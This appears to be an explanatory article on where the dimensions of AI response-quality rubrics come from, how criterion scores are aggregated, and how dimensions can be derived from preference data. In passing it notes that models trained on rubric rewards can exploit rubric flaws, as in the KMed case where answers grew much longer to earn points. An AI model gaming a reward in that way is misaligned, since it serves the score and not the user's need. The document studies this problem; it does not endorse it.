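# Where the dimensions of response-quality rubrics come from and what they omit

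## What is a response-quality rubric, and how do separate scores become one?

A response-quality rubric is a written guide that lists what to look for in an AI system's answers and how to score them. The person or language model that applies the rubric is called the rater, and a language model rater is also called a model judge. AI developers use rubrics to compare models, label data and train new models. Most rubrics divide answer quality into parts with separate scores, which are usually combined into one number.

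Schools were the first to use scoring rubrics. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), James Popham, an emeritus professor of education at UCLA, traced the word to the red section headings in books that Christian monks copied (*ruber* is Latin for red). Specialists who scored students' compositions later adopted the word for their scoring rules. Popham described two ways to use these rules. In holistic scoring, the rater considers all the criteria together and gives one overall judgment. In analytic scoring, the rater scores each criterion separately and may then total the scores.

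The two methods can disagree about the same pair of answers. Suppose someone tells a medical chatbot that their neck and abdomen hurt after a car accident, and asks what the cause could be. This is a real training prompt, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces in part with its 32-item rubric, but the two answers that follow are invented.

Answer A is three sentences long. It tells the person to go to an emergency department now and not to drive, because abdominal pain after a crash can come from internal bleeding, and neck pain can come from a spinal injury. Answer B is a page long. It explains that whiplash is common after a car accident, that a seat belt can bruise the abdomen and that other causes are possible. It recommends rest, ice and a doctor's appointment next week. Its last paragraph lists fainting, a swollen belly and numb arms as reasons to seek urgent help.

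| Four of the 32 items | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | met | met |
| Avoids a single certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | not met | met |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after a collision | 7 | not met | met |
| Points | 34 | 17 | 34 |

B wins two to one on points, but a doctor judging each answer as a whole would very likely choose A, because following B would mean sending home someone who may be bleeding internally.

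Four items out of 32 are a lopsided sample, and the full rubric does include urgent care. But analytic and holistic scores also disagree in measurements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a small model whose score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training on medical rubrics. Two model judges then compared its answers with the original model's without seeing any rubric. Both preferred the original model, one in about two thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all. In writing tasks both judges preferred the trained model, so analytic and holistic scores don't always disagree.

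### Fixed dimensions and prompt-specific criteria

Each row of the table is a criterion, a single requirement that a rater checks in a response. These criteria apply to only one prompt, so a criterion about whiplash would be irrelevant to an answer about the solubility of boric acid.

A dimension is a general quality, such as correctness or clarity, that raters score for every response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a short, fixed list of dimensions. It covers whether a response is free of factual errors, answers every essential part of the prompt in sufficient detail, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. They also had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, averaging 7.5 criteria per rubric.

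The line between the two kinds is not sharp. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats them as the same object at different degrees of generality, with rubrics for a whole domain in between. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), instead sorts rubrics by how fine-grained they are. It separates analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions, from "atomic" ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

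Popham disliked both extremes because criteria for a single task give a teacher nothing to use in the next lesson, while very general criteria don't specify what makes a response good. He acknowledged that scorers work faster and agree with one another more when they use task-specific criteria. Those advantages matter more to AI developers, who can have a model write a new rubric for every prompt. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, models trained on the fixed list did worse than models trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the difference to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. This is plausible, but the fixed list was also shorter and gave every item the same weight.

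Evaluations use both kinds. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write research reports, uses one benchmark of 100 questions that grades every report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It uses another of 101 questions in which a model judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on weighted criteria. Fixed dimensions let researchers compare how readable different systems' reports are across all topics. A prompt-specific criterion can check whether a report contains a particular fact.

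In data labelling, raters attach judgments to answers so that others can train or test models on them, and the labels need not come from a rubric at all. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a pool of 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of reports as wholes, three experts to each pair, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers used these overall preferences to train a model that writes a rubric for each query. Its rubrics picked the report that people preferred in 65.7% of the test pairs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, collected both sorts of label from practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks: 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices between two answers. (The choices recovered the intended order of quality far better.)

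Rubric-based training uses the score as a reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), a model judge scores each, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a reward model that uses fixed dimensions, including clarity, coherence, creativity and emotional resonance. A flaw in a rubric does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model makes thousands of attempts and any that exploit the flaw are rewarded.

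### From many scores to one

Training needs a single number for each answer, and so does a ranking of models. The rule that produces it is the aggregation. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call summing or averaging the default, with a weighted sum where some criteria matter more than others. In its normalized form the weighted sum is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

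where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of criterion *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on it, often 1 for met and 0 for not met. For the accident prompt, answer A gets (8 + 9 + 0 + 0) / 34 = 0.50 and answer B gets (8 + 9 + 10 + 7) / 34 = 1.00. Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with four criteria and a prompt with thirty on the same scale.

A rubric can score each criterion on a scale instead of yes or no. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another paper on research agents, has a model judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4 and rescales the grade to run from 0 to 1. The rubric score then enters a second weighted sum, where it counts for half of the reward and formatting, citations and search behaviour make up the rest.

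Adding scores lets a high score on one criterion compensate for a failure on another. The full accident rubric has 32 criteria, with weights that add up to 233. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into four groups, and the group on recognising the emergency accounts for 59 points. An answer that failed everything in that group and met every other criterion would still score 174/233, or 0.75.

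A rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same property. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. Six criteria have positive weights, which total 22 points, and the criterion for the safe dose is worth 5. An answer that gets everything right except the requested dose scores 17/22, or 0.77. Yet the dose criterion is labeled essential, a label that Gunjal and colleagues had told the model writing the rubric to use only "if missing, the response is invalid".

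The same rubric has a seventh item with a weight of −1, for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. If the denominator includes the −1, a perfect answer scores 22/21, above full marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides by the sum of the positive weights only and limits the score to between 0 and 1. For training, Gunjal and colleagues rephrased the penalties so that avoiding a mistake earns points. They also replaced the individual weights with one value per label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for an avoided mistake. With those values, the answer without the dose scores 0.81.

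Criteria with equal weights can still affect the total unequally because, as Fan and colleagues point out, a model judge distinguishes responses that meet a criterion from those that don't more sharply for some criteria than for others. Adding scores is legitimate only under certain conditions, which decision theorists worked out long before language models existed.

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. A model judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge gets the answer and the whole list of criteria, labeled by importance, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The judge is instructed to "consider all rubrics holistically". Gunjal and colleagues also tested having the judge give a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, which produced weaker models than implicit aggregation did.

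With explicit aggregation, anyone who has the verdicts on answers A and B can recompute the scores of 0.50 and 1.00 and see which criterion caused the gap. With implicit aggregation, a judge might rank A above B, and its rating wouldn't show how much weight it gave the warning signs.

The way scores are combined affects what a model learns. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a medical model on the same criteria in two ways, one using explicit aggregation, which sums the scores for each criterion, and the other using a single overall score from a judge. On the hard portion of HealthBench, explicit aggregation scored higher, 56.2 to 50.5, but after an adjustment that penalises long answers, it scored much lower, 3.8 to 31.9. Its answers had grown to about twice the length of the others. The report suggests one possible explanation, that a judge stops raising the overall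 score once further criteria no longer change its opinion, while a sum increases with each criterion met. The experiment does not isolate this effect.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

Evidence about rubrics comes largely in three terms from statistics and psychological measurement.

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Near 1, answers that score high on one quality nearly always score high on the other; near 0, the scores have no such link; below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, reports that overall scores correlate strongly with the scores for separate aspects of writing. This may be because good writers are good at most aspects. The study also names another possibility, halo, in which the rater's overall impression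 influences the separate scores. Both would produce a strong correlation, so the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

A score is reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same one. A total can be much more reliable than its parts. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays by students and language models, measured agreement between raters on an index where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for the total score, but 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing. A reader who saw only the total would not know how little the raters agreed about phrasing.

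A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. The quality it is meant to measure, such as clarity, is called the construct, and raters have to infer it from the text because nobody can observe it directly. Reliable scores can still be invalid. Yang and colleagues warn that raters who agree may have converged on surface cues that are only loosely connected to quality. For example, two raters who both gave clarity points for bullet lists would agree perfectly but might be measuring only formatting.

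### Three charges

Critics of splitting quality into parts make three charges, and the rubrics above contain a possible instance of each.

Scoring each criterion separately may miss what an overall judgment would catch. None of the four criteria in the table covers whether the injured person will get to a hospital in time, which is the first thing a doctor would want to know about the answer.

A rubric's total may count the same quality twice. Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as independent of one another, but independence is harder to achieve than to require. The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for applying the dosing formula and 3 more for showing the steps of that calculation. One line of arithmetic can therefore earn 8 of the 22 points, while the safe dose earns 5. The result of that arithmetic is 780, the amount the patient should not get all at once.

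Scoring qualities separately may also create conflicts that exist only in the rubric. The fixed list in *Rubrics as Rewards* has one criterion for sufficient detail and another for conciseness. These can seem to conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. A person reading the answer may see no trade-off and just find the length about right for the question.

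## Who chose the dimensions of the best-known rubrics, and on what grounds?

Small teams chose nearly all the dimensions of the best-known rubrics, usually for an evaluation they were about to run themselves. Some argued for their list in a sentence or two, others took it from an earlier evaluation, and few compared it with a different list. Many of the dimensions' names are much older than chatbots, and several have changed meaning since they were first used.

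### Two dimensions for translation

*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) is an appendix to a report on machine translation by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government. John B. Carroll of Harvard's Graduate School of Education ran the experiment. In a longer article with the same title, Carroll (1966) explained that he wanted to measure every dimension "logically necessary and essential" to an adequate translation. Drawing on the committee's discussions, he settled on two, intelligibility and fidelity, but offered little further argument for stopping there. An intelligible translation reads like normal, well-edited prose, and a faithful one distorts the meaning of the original as little as possible.

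Carroll built the intelligibility scale by sorting about 200 translated sentences into nine piles that seemed equally far apart, then writing a description of each pile. He measured fidelity backwards, on a scale he called informativeness. A rater read the translation, then the original, and rated how much the original added. If it added a lot, the translation had lost a lot. Eighteen students who knew no Russian and eighteen readers of Russian applied both scales to six translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines. (The students compared each sentence with a careful English translation instead of the Russian.)

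One sentence in the book means that far from every machine can be called an automaton. A published human translation rendered it as "each machine is far from being called an automaton", which is readable but wrong. The students rated this translation 8.33 out of 9 for intelligibility. They then rated the correct version 5.67 for informativeness, close to the point Carroll had labelled "clearly informative".

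Such sentences show that intelligibility and fidelity can differ, but there weren't many of them. The two ratings put the six translations in almost the same order when averaged over whole translations. Carroll therefore argued for keeping both on the conceptual ground that a translation could in principle have either quality without the other.

He also admitted that intelligibility was not a single quality. Adjacent points differed mostly in style and word choice near the top of his scale, and mostly in syntax near the bottom. He defended the scale on the grounds that translations did seem to line up along it and that raters could apply it reliably. But the scale therefore measures different things for good and bad systems, and what it measures changes as systems improve.

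The next pair of dimensions came from DARPA, the US military's research agency (called ARPA for part of the 1990s), which was funding three machine translation systems with different methods and source languages. In its 1992 evaluation, panels of professional translators graded the output using a scheme modelled on the US government's scheme for grading human translators. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, saw an advantage in using a scheme developed by others for another purpose, because this kept some biases out. But the evaluators had trouble finding enough experts who could spare a week or more and getting them to agree. They also had to alter the scheme because the machine translations contained so many errors, and such odd ones.

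They replaced the panels with raters who spoke only English and scored adequacy and fluency. For adequacy, raters read a professional translation split into fragments and judged how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the machine translation. For fluency, raters judged whether each sentence of the machine translation read like good English, without seeing the professional one.

In *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) credited the adequacy method to Tom Crystal of DARPA and justified the change by rating time, sensitivity and ease of reuse. A panelist had needed 26 minutes for each passage, whereas a rater needed 11 for adequacy and 4 for fluency. The new scores also separated the systems more sharply relative to the noise in the ratings. These are good reasons to prefer one measuring method to another, but they don't establish that a translation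 has two qualities that matter, or that those qualities are adequacy and fluency.

The DARPA evaluators' adequacy and fluency roughly correspond to Carroll's fidelity and intelligibility. Carroll had used the word "adequacy" more broadly, for the overall quality that his two scales jointly represented. The definition of fluency changed within a year. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, reported that it had covered only whether a sentence was well formed, and that they had modified it for the 1994 evaluation to allow for the influence of context.

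### Summaries and conversations

From 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested summarization programs on news articles in a yearly evaluation, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). A group of summarization experts had written a roadmap for it. According to *DUC in context*, a history of the first six years, the organizers tried from the start to judge both how well formed a summary's language was and how far its content agreed with summaries that people had written. *DUC in context* acknowledges that these dimensions are not independent, because a rater can't easily tell what a badly garbled summary covers.

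By 2005 NIST was dividing the language side into five questions. Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2005*, defined them as follows:

- Grammaticality: no formatting debris, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences.
- Non-redundancy: no unnecessary repetition.
- Referential clarity: the reader can easily tell who or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to.
- Focus: every sentence relates to the rest of the summary.
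- Structure and coherence: the summary builds from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related information.

Dang introduced the questions with the words "as in past DUCs" and gave no reason for choosing these five. For content, assessors scored responsiveness, meaning how much of the information in the summary helped to answer the question. This score had also covered readability in earlier years, but NIST restricted it to content in 2005 because, Dang explained, NIST needed an inexpensive manual measure of coverage.

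NIST did not report a score that combined readability with content, and its results show that rankings on such a score would have depended heavily on the weights. A baseline program that returned the first 250 words of the most recent article ranked first of 32 automatic systems on four of the five language questions, but 29th on responsiveness. The system that ranked first on responsiveness came last on grammaticality. Participants could work on whichever scores they cared about, so nobody had to decide how much weight to give grammar relative to content.

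Fabbri and colleagues (2021) drew on the DUC questions for *SummEval*, a collection of ratings widely used to test automatic measures of summary quality. Its four dimensions follow an earlier study by some of the same researchers: coherence (the quality of the sentences taken together), consistency (factual agreement with the source article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences), and relevance (the selection of important content).

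These dimensions were chosen mainly by loosely adapting DUC's questions. The wording for coherence comes from DUC's question on structure and coherence, but the wording for fluency comes from its question on grammaticality. Repetition no longer had its own score. Raters were to penalize it under relevance, so a fault that NIST had counted against a summary's language now counted against its choice of content.

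Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) at Google rated the replies of their chatbot LaMDA for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. A sensible reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict what the chatbot said earlier. They also rated specificity because rating sensibleness alone rewards evasive replies. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness. A specific reply is one that would not fit many other conversations. If someone says they love the Eurovision Song Contest, "Me too" is sensible but not specific.

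Google had already used sensibleness and specificity to rate an earlier chatbot, Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues added interestingness because better models had begun to produce replies that were sensible and specific but still dull, such as explaining that one throws a ball by picking it up and then throwing it. They scored safety and factual grounding separately. Each addition addressed a kind of bad reply that the existing dimensions missed. Designers who add dimensions this way find only the faults that current models make obvious, so they can't tell when to stop adding them.

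### Rubrics for assistants

"Helpful, honest, harmless" began as a definition of an aligned AI rather than a scoring guide. Askell and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A helpful assistant clearly tries to do what the user asks and asks for more information when it needs it. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't mislead people about itself. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

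Askell and colleagues chose "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because the words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI. They acknowledged that the criteria were ambiguous and could conflict. How memorable the words are has little to do with whether raters can score the three qualities separately. When Anthropic collected human preferences on a large scale the following year, it asked about helpfulness and harmlessness but not honesty.

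For the dataset *UltraFeedback*, Cui and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 rate answers to about 64,000 prompts on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness. Truthfulness concerns whether the facts are right, and honesty whether the answer expresses a suitable degree of confidence. Cui and colleagues split the overall judgment to make rating less ambiguous, which is a reason to use several aspects but would support four others equally well.

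For Nvidia's dataset HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, gave a reason for every attribute. About 200 people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four attributes that were supposed to explain it:

- Correctness is the inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors, and coherence is consistency and clarity of expression. Wang and colleagues considered both critical if users are to trust an answer.
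- Complexity is intellectual depth, from what anyone with basic language skills could write to what only an expert could. It matters, they argued, because "people tend to trust experts more".
- Verbosity is the amount of detail. They included it because earlier studies had found that it correlates with human preferences.

Wang and colleagues, who called the set "not exhaustive", based it on problems with models they had trained on Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers had rated for quality, creativity and humor. Some of the models' answers were factually wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy, and each of the four attributes corresponds to one of these faults. They dropped creativity and humor because these don't help with tasks such as text classification and could be counterproductive in formal business settings.

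The reasons for including complexity and verbosity are weaker than the others because they concern what impresses people. Trust in experts justifies an expert-sounding answer only if the expertise is real. If raters prefer long answers, it may be for the useful detail or just for the length. Wang and colleagues made the dataset partly to stop models from learning to favor long answers simply for being long. A separate verbosity score can help a model tell length from quality, but that doesn't make verbosity part of what is good about an answer.

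For OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following. This is the best-supported rubric of those discussed so far, but the physicians' expertise supports the criteria rather than the choice of axes. A physician who writes that an answer must advise emergency care is making a medical judgment, but assigning that criterion to completeness or context awareness is a separate decision that determines what a low score on either axis means.

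By 2026 developers were also using rubrics written by models, with no person choosing each item. The stated ground for the rubrics in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is that their criteria should predict which reports people prefer. Fixed lists also remain in use. *Dr.Credit* has four dimensions for research reports, two of which share names with older ones: instruction following, which appears in UltraFeedback and HealthBench, and readability, which was DUC's heading for its five language questions.

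| Rubric | Dimensions | Who chose them | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Intelligibility, fidelity (measured as informativeness) | Carroll, after committee discussions | Designer's judgment: "logically necessary and essential" |
| DARPA, 1993–94 | Adequacy, fluency | Evaluation contractors and a DARPA official | Practical need: cheaper and more sensitive than expert panels |
| DUC, 2005 | Grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity, focus, structure and coherence; responsiveness | NIST | Inheritance for the language questions; cost for responsiveness as a measure of content only |
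| SummEval, 2021 | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | Summarization researchers | Inheritance from an earlier study and DUC |
| Helpful, honest, harmless, 2021 | The three in the name | Anthropic researchers | Designers' judgment: "simple and memorable" |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Sensibleness, specificity, interestingness | Google researchers | Inheritance for two; designers' judgment for the third, to catch dull replies |
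| UltraFeedback, 2023 | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Academic and industry researchers | Less ambiguous rating, which is a reason for splitting but not for these four |
| HelpSteer, 2023 | Correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity; overall helpfulness | Nvidia researchers | Product need, with a reason for each attribute |
| HealthBench, 2025 | Accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness, instruction following | Physicians wrote the criteria; OpenAI researchers organized them by axis | Expert elicitation for the criteria |
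| Query-specific rubrics, 2026 | Different for each query | A trained language model | Agreement with people's overall preferences |

The rows are hard to compare because the rubrics define and group qualities differently. HelpSteer's correctness requires an answer to be free of errors and include all the pertinent facts, while HealthBench scores accuracy and completeness separately. A true but incomplete answer would lose points for correctness in HelpSteer, but in HealthBench it could score well on accuracy and badly on completeness. SummEval defines consistency as agreement with a source article, whereas HelpSteer makes consistency part of coherence, along with clarity of expression.

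### Two hundred names for seventy-one qualities

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examines 165 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on text-generating systems. Nine annotators found 478 evaluations of single qualities in these papers, under 204 different names. They grouped the evaluations by what each appeared to measure, using definitions and the questions put to raters, and ended up with 71 distinct criteria. They found no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations.

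"Fluency" was the most confused name. Papers used it in 15 senses, many of which covered more than one quality. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations*, cite a paper on generating questions that defined a fluent question as one that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". When a question is grammatical but makes no sense, each rater has to decide how much grammar and logic count, and raters may decide differently. Each score is then a weighted sum of the two, with no record of the weights.

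A different team would probably have arrived at a number other than 71. Howcroft and colleagues tested whether their annotators agreed on which criterion a paper had measured, using an index on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the second test, the nine annotators reached 0.12 working alone, and pairs who first settled on a joint answer reached 0.19. The team blamed the low figures partly on missing information in the papers and partly on names that covered several criteria at once, and it revised its guidelines once more before the final round. The 204 names are still a problem, because readers can't work out what an evaluation measured if nine specialists can't.

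Belz, Mille and Thomson later built a standard taxonomy, QCET. They combined the earlier survey with two new ones, covering 933 evaluations in all, and defined 114 criteria. (A longer account of the taxonomy lists 111.) They identified each criterion by what counts as a better system in an evaluation, regardless of the number of raters, the scale or the wording of the label. Two evaluations measure the same criterion if "better" means the same thing in both.

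Belz and colleagues also distinguish three types of criteria, which matters when adding up scores. Some criteria, such as spelling accuracy, count errors, so a perfect score has a definite meaning. Others, such as how humanlike a text is, have a good end and a bad end but no general definition of perfection. The third type, which they call features, has no end that is always better. Complexity is a feature because a program that simplifies texts should produce less of it, while a program that writes stories should perhaps produce more.

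By that test, HelpSteer's complexity and verbosity are features, and more of either is not generally better. Yet Wang and colleagues used the dataset to train a model that could aim for a requested score on each attribute, and by default they requested the maximum for every HelpSteer attribute, including verbosity. Putting a positive weight on verbosity in a weighted sum would also assume that more is better.

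Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) based *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* on the criteria that researchers already used. They call this approach strictly descriptive and do not try to decide which qualities deserve a score. They argue that a prescriptive list would be very hard to justify objectively and might rest only on individual opinion, which is a fair description of how several of the lists in the table came about. The taxonomy therefore can't include a quality that researchers never thought to measure. It also leaves social, legal and ethical criteria to other taxonomies, so it largely excludes harmlessness, one of the three criteria in "helpful, honest, harmless".

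### When nearly every answer is fluent

A dimension's role can change with the models being rated, even if its definition stays the same. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept HelpSteer's five attributes but took most of the answers from stronger models. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and they concluded that producing coherent answers was "no longer a challenge" for such models. Coherence also became a weaker predictor of overall helpfulness, with the correlation falling from 0.63 to 0.50, while correctness became a stronger one.

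The stronger models are probably only part of the explanation. The prompts also changed, from business tasks with long documents to ordinary chatbot conversations, and at least three people rated each answer instead of one. But when almost every answer is coherent, coherence can't explain much of the difference between good and bad answers, even if an incoherent answer would fail badly. A low correlation in such data is therefore weak evidence of how much coherence matters to readers.

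The move to conversations also made the definition of coherence ambiguous. Prompts in the first dataset had a single turn, so coherence could only be a property of the answer itself. About 29% of the prompts in the second had several turns, and Wang and colleagues had to clarify for the raters whether coherence should consider the earlier turns. An answer that reads well but contradicts the assistant's previous message is coherent only if the earlier turns are ignored. Thoppilan and colleagues would have called that fault a lack of sensibleness.

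In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation for the names of evaluation criteria. They found that fluency and grammaticality are also receding in research at large, and suggest that researchers may increasingly take both for granted. Among papers with human evaluation, the share that mention faithfulness rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. Because the study counted words, some of the rise could come from papers that discuss faithfulness without evaluating it, and the word may not mean the same thing in every paper.

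Schmidtová and colleagues attribute the rise of faithfulness as a criterion to research on hallucination, in which language models state things that are false or unsupported by their sources. They also found that early translation research used the criterion, which then largely disappeared for years. In 1966, Carroll's students gave a translated sentence about automatons 8.33 for intelligibility, although it got the meaning wrong. Machine translations of the time rarely read that well, but current models' answers nearly always do, so a fluency score now does little to help a rater decide whether to believe an answer.

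## Can the dimensions be found in data instead of being chosen?

Researchers can find dimensions in data by collecting overall judgments first and then working out which qualities explain them. Diederich, French and Carlton, researchers at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, did this in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They had 53 readers sort 300 essays by college freshmen into nine piles by general merit. The readers included teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives, and nobody told them what merit meant.

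About a third of the essays received all nine possible grades from one reader or another, and 94% received at least seven different grades. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers.

To look for order in the rest, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, which takes a table of correlations and searches for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could have produced it. Psychologists usually apply it to correlations between tests. Diederich and colleagues applied it to correlations between readers, which are high when two readers favor the same essays. They found five factors and used the readers' comments on the essays to name them:

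- Ideas: relevance, clarity, development and persuasiveness.
- Form: organization and analysis.
- Flavor: style, interest and sincerity.
- Mechanics: errors in grammar, punctuation and the like.
- Wording: the choice and arrangement of words.

The five factors are kinds of reader, though they look like qualities of an essay. The title of French (1961), *Schools of Thought in Judging Excellence of English Themes*, describes them better. The mechanics factor reflects a group of readers whose grades rose and fell together and who commented a lot on errors. It doesn't show that any one reader can score mechanics separately from ideas.

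The number of schools can also differ from study to study. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), Torgerson and Green had already applied the same inverted method to 20 readers and 38 essays. They found one large general factor, which indicated considerable agreement among the readers, and three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance.

Diederich's later scale for grading essays nevertheless asked every teacher to score ideas, organization, wording and flavor, along with several kinds of mechanics. The "six traits" rubric that spread through American schools from the 1980s has a similar list: ideas, organization, voice, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. Disagreements between readers had become parts of quality that each reader was supposed to score. Suppose one group of readers would give an original but badly spelled essay an 8 and another would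 give it a 3. A rubric with points for both ideas and mechanics will produce a score in between, which may match neither group's opinion. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, a review of a 2014 collection of Diederich's mostly unpublished papers, argues that the papers call for reinterpreting both the factor analysis and the scale.

### From choices to criteria

Current methods start with pairs of AI answers and a record of which answer in each pair a rater preferred. A language model then does the interpreting that Diederich and colleagues did with readers' comments. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out a procedure that several later methods resemble:

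1. A model reads a pair, sees which answer won and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more concise answer".
2. A program groups proposals with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to many pairs, and the program counts how often the principle picks the winner.
4. The most accurate principles form a short "constitution". To test it, a model uses the constitution to predict raters' choices, ideally on pairs that played no part in the earlier steps.

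Findeis and colleagues also tried the procedure on human preferences that they had reversed. The resulting principles helped a model predict the reversed choices, as they should if the method describes preferences, so successful prediction doesn't show that the principles are good.

In step 1 the model can only propose reasons that occur to it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues reduce this limitation by finding the differences between answers first and naming them later. They turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference between two answers with a few features. A language model reads examples in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. Finally, a statistical model estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred.

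Across seven datasets, a few of these features accounted for most of what an uninterpretable model could predict about people's choices. However, the preferences differed between datasets. Reddit users, for example, liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. Dimensions found in one dataset may therefore describe its raters, much as Diederich's factors described his readers.

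### How many dimensions does a list contain?

Another problem is that a long list of criteria may contain only a few distinct qualities. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model list the criteria on which two answers differ and then merge similar criteria over several rounds. The model should merge two criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. Carroll's intelligibility and fidelity would remain separate under this test, because a translation can be readable but wrong.

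On UltraFeedback, merging reduced 3,151 proposed criteria to 711. Roy and colleagues kept the 40 that combined at least ten of the original proposals, and from these selected 20 that were common but varied. They then had a model judge score answers on all 20 and calculated the list's effective dimensionality:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

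The λs are the eigenvalues of the scores' covariance matrix. Each is the scores' variance along one of several uncorrelated directions, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is that direction's share of the total variance. If two criteria have equally variable, uncorrelated scores, each direction has half the variance and *D* is 2. If their correlation is 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and *D* falls to about 1.4. If they always agree, *D* is 1.

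Roy and colleagues compared their criteria with those from other methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and AutoRule. The results on UltraFeedback were:

| Method | Criteria | Average share that apply to a prompt | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 4 | 63% | 4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 10 |
| AutoRule | 25 | 40% | 18 |
| PReMISE, most common criteria | 20 | 58% | 15 |
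| PReMISE, criteria that favor winners | 20 | 34% | 11 |

PReMISE's 20 criteria have an effective dimensionality of 15, which suggests relatively little repetition, but random scoring errors also raise this figure. A judge that scored every criterion at random would produce an effective dimensionality close to 20, because the scores would be uncorrelated. Three model judges agreed only moderately when they applied the PReMISE criteria to UltraFeedback (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the 15 dimensions may be noise.

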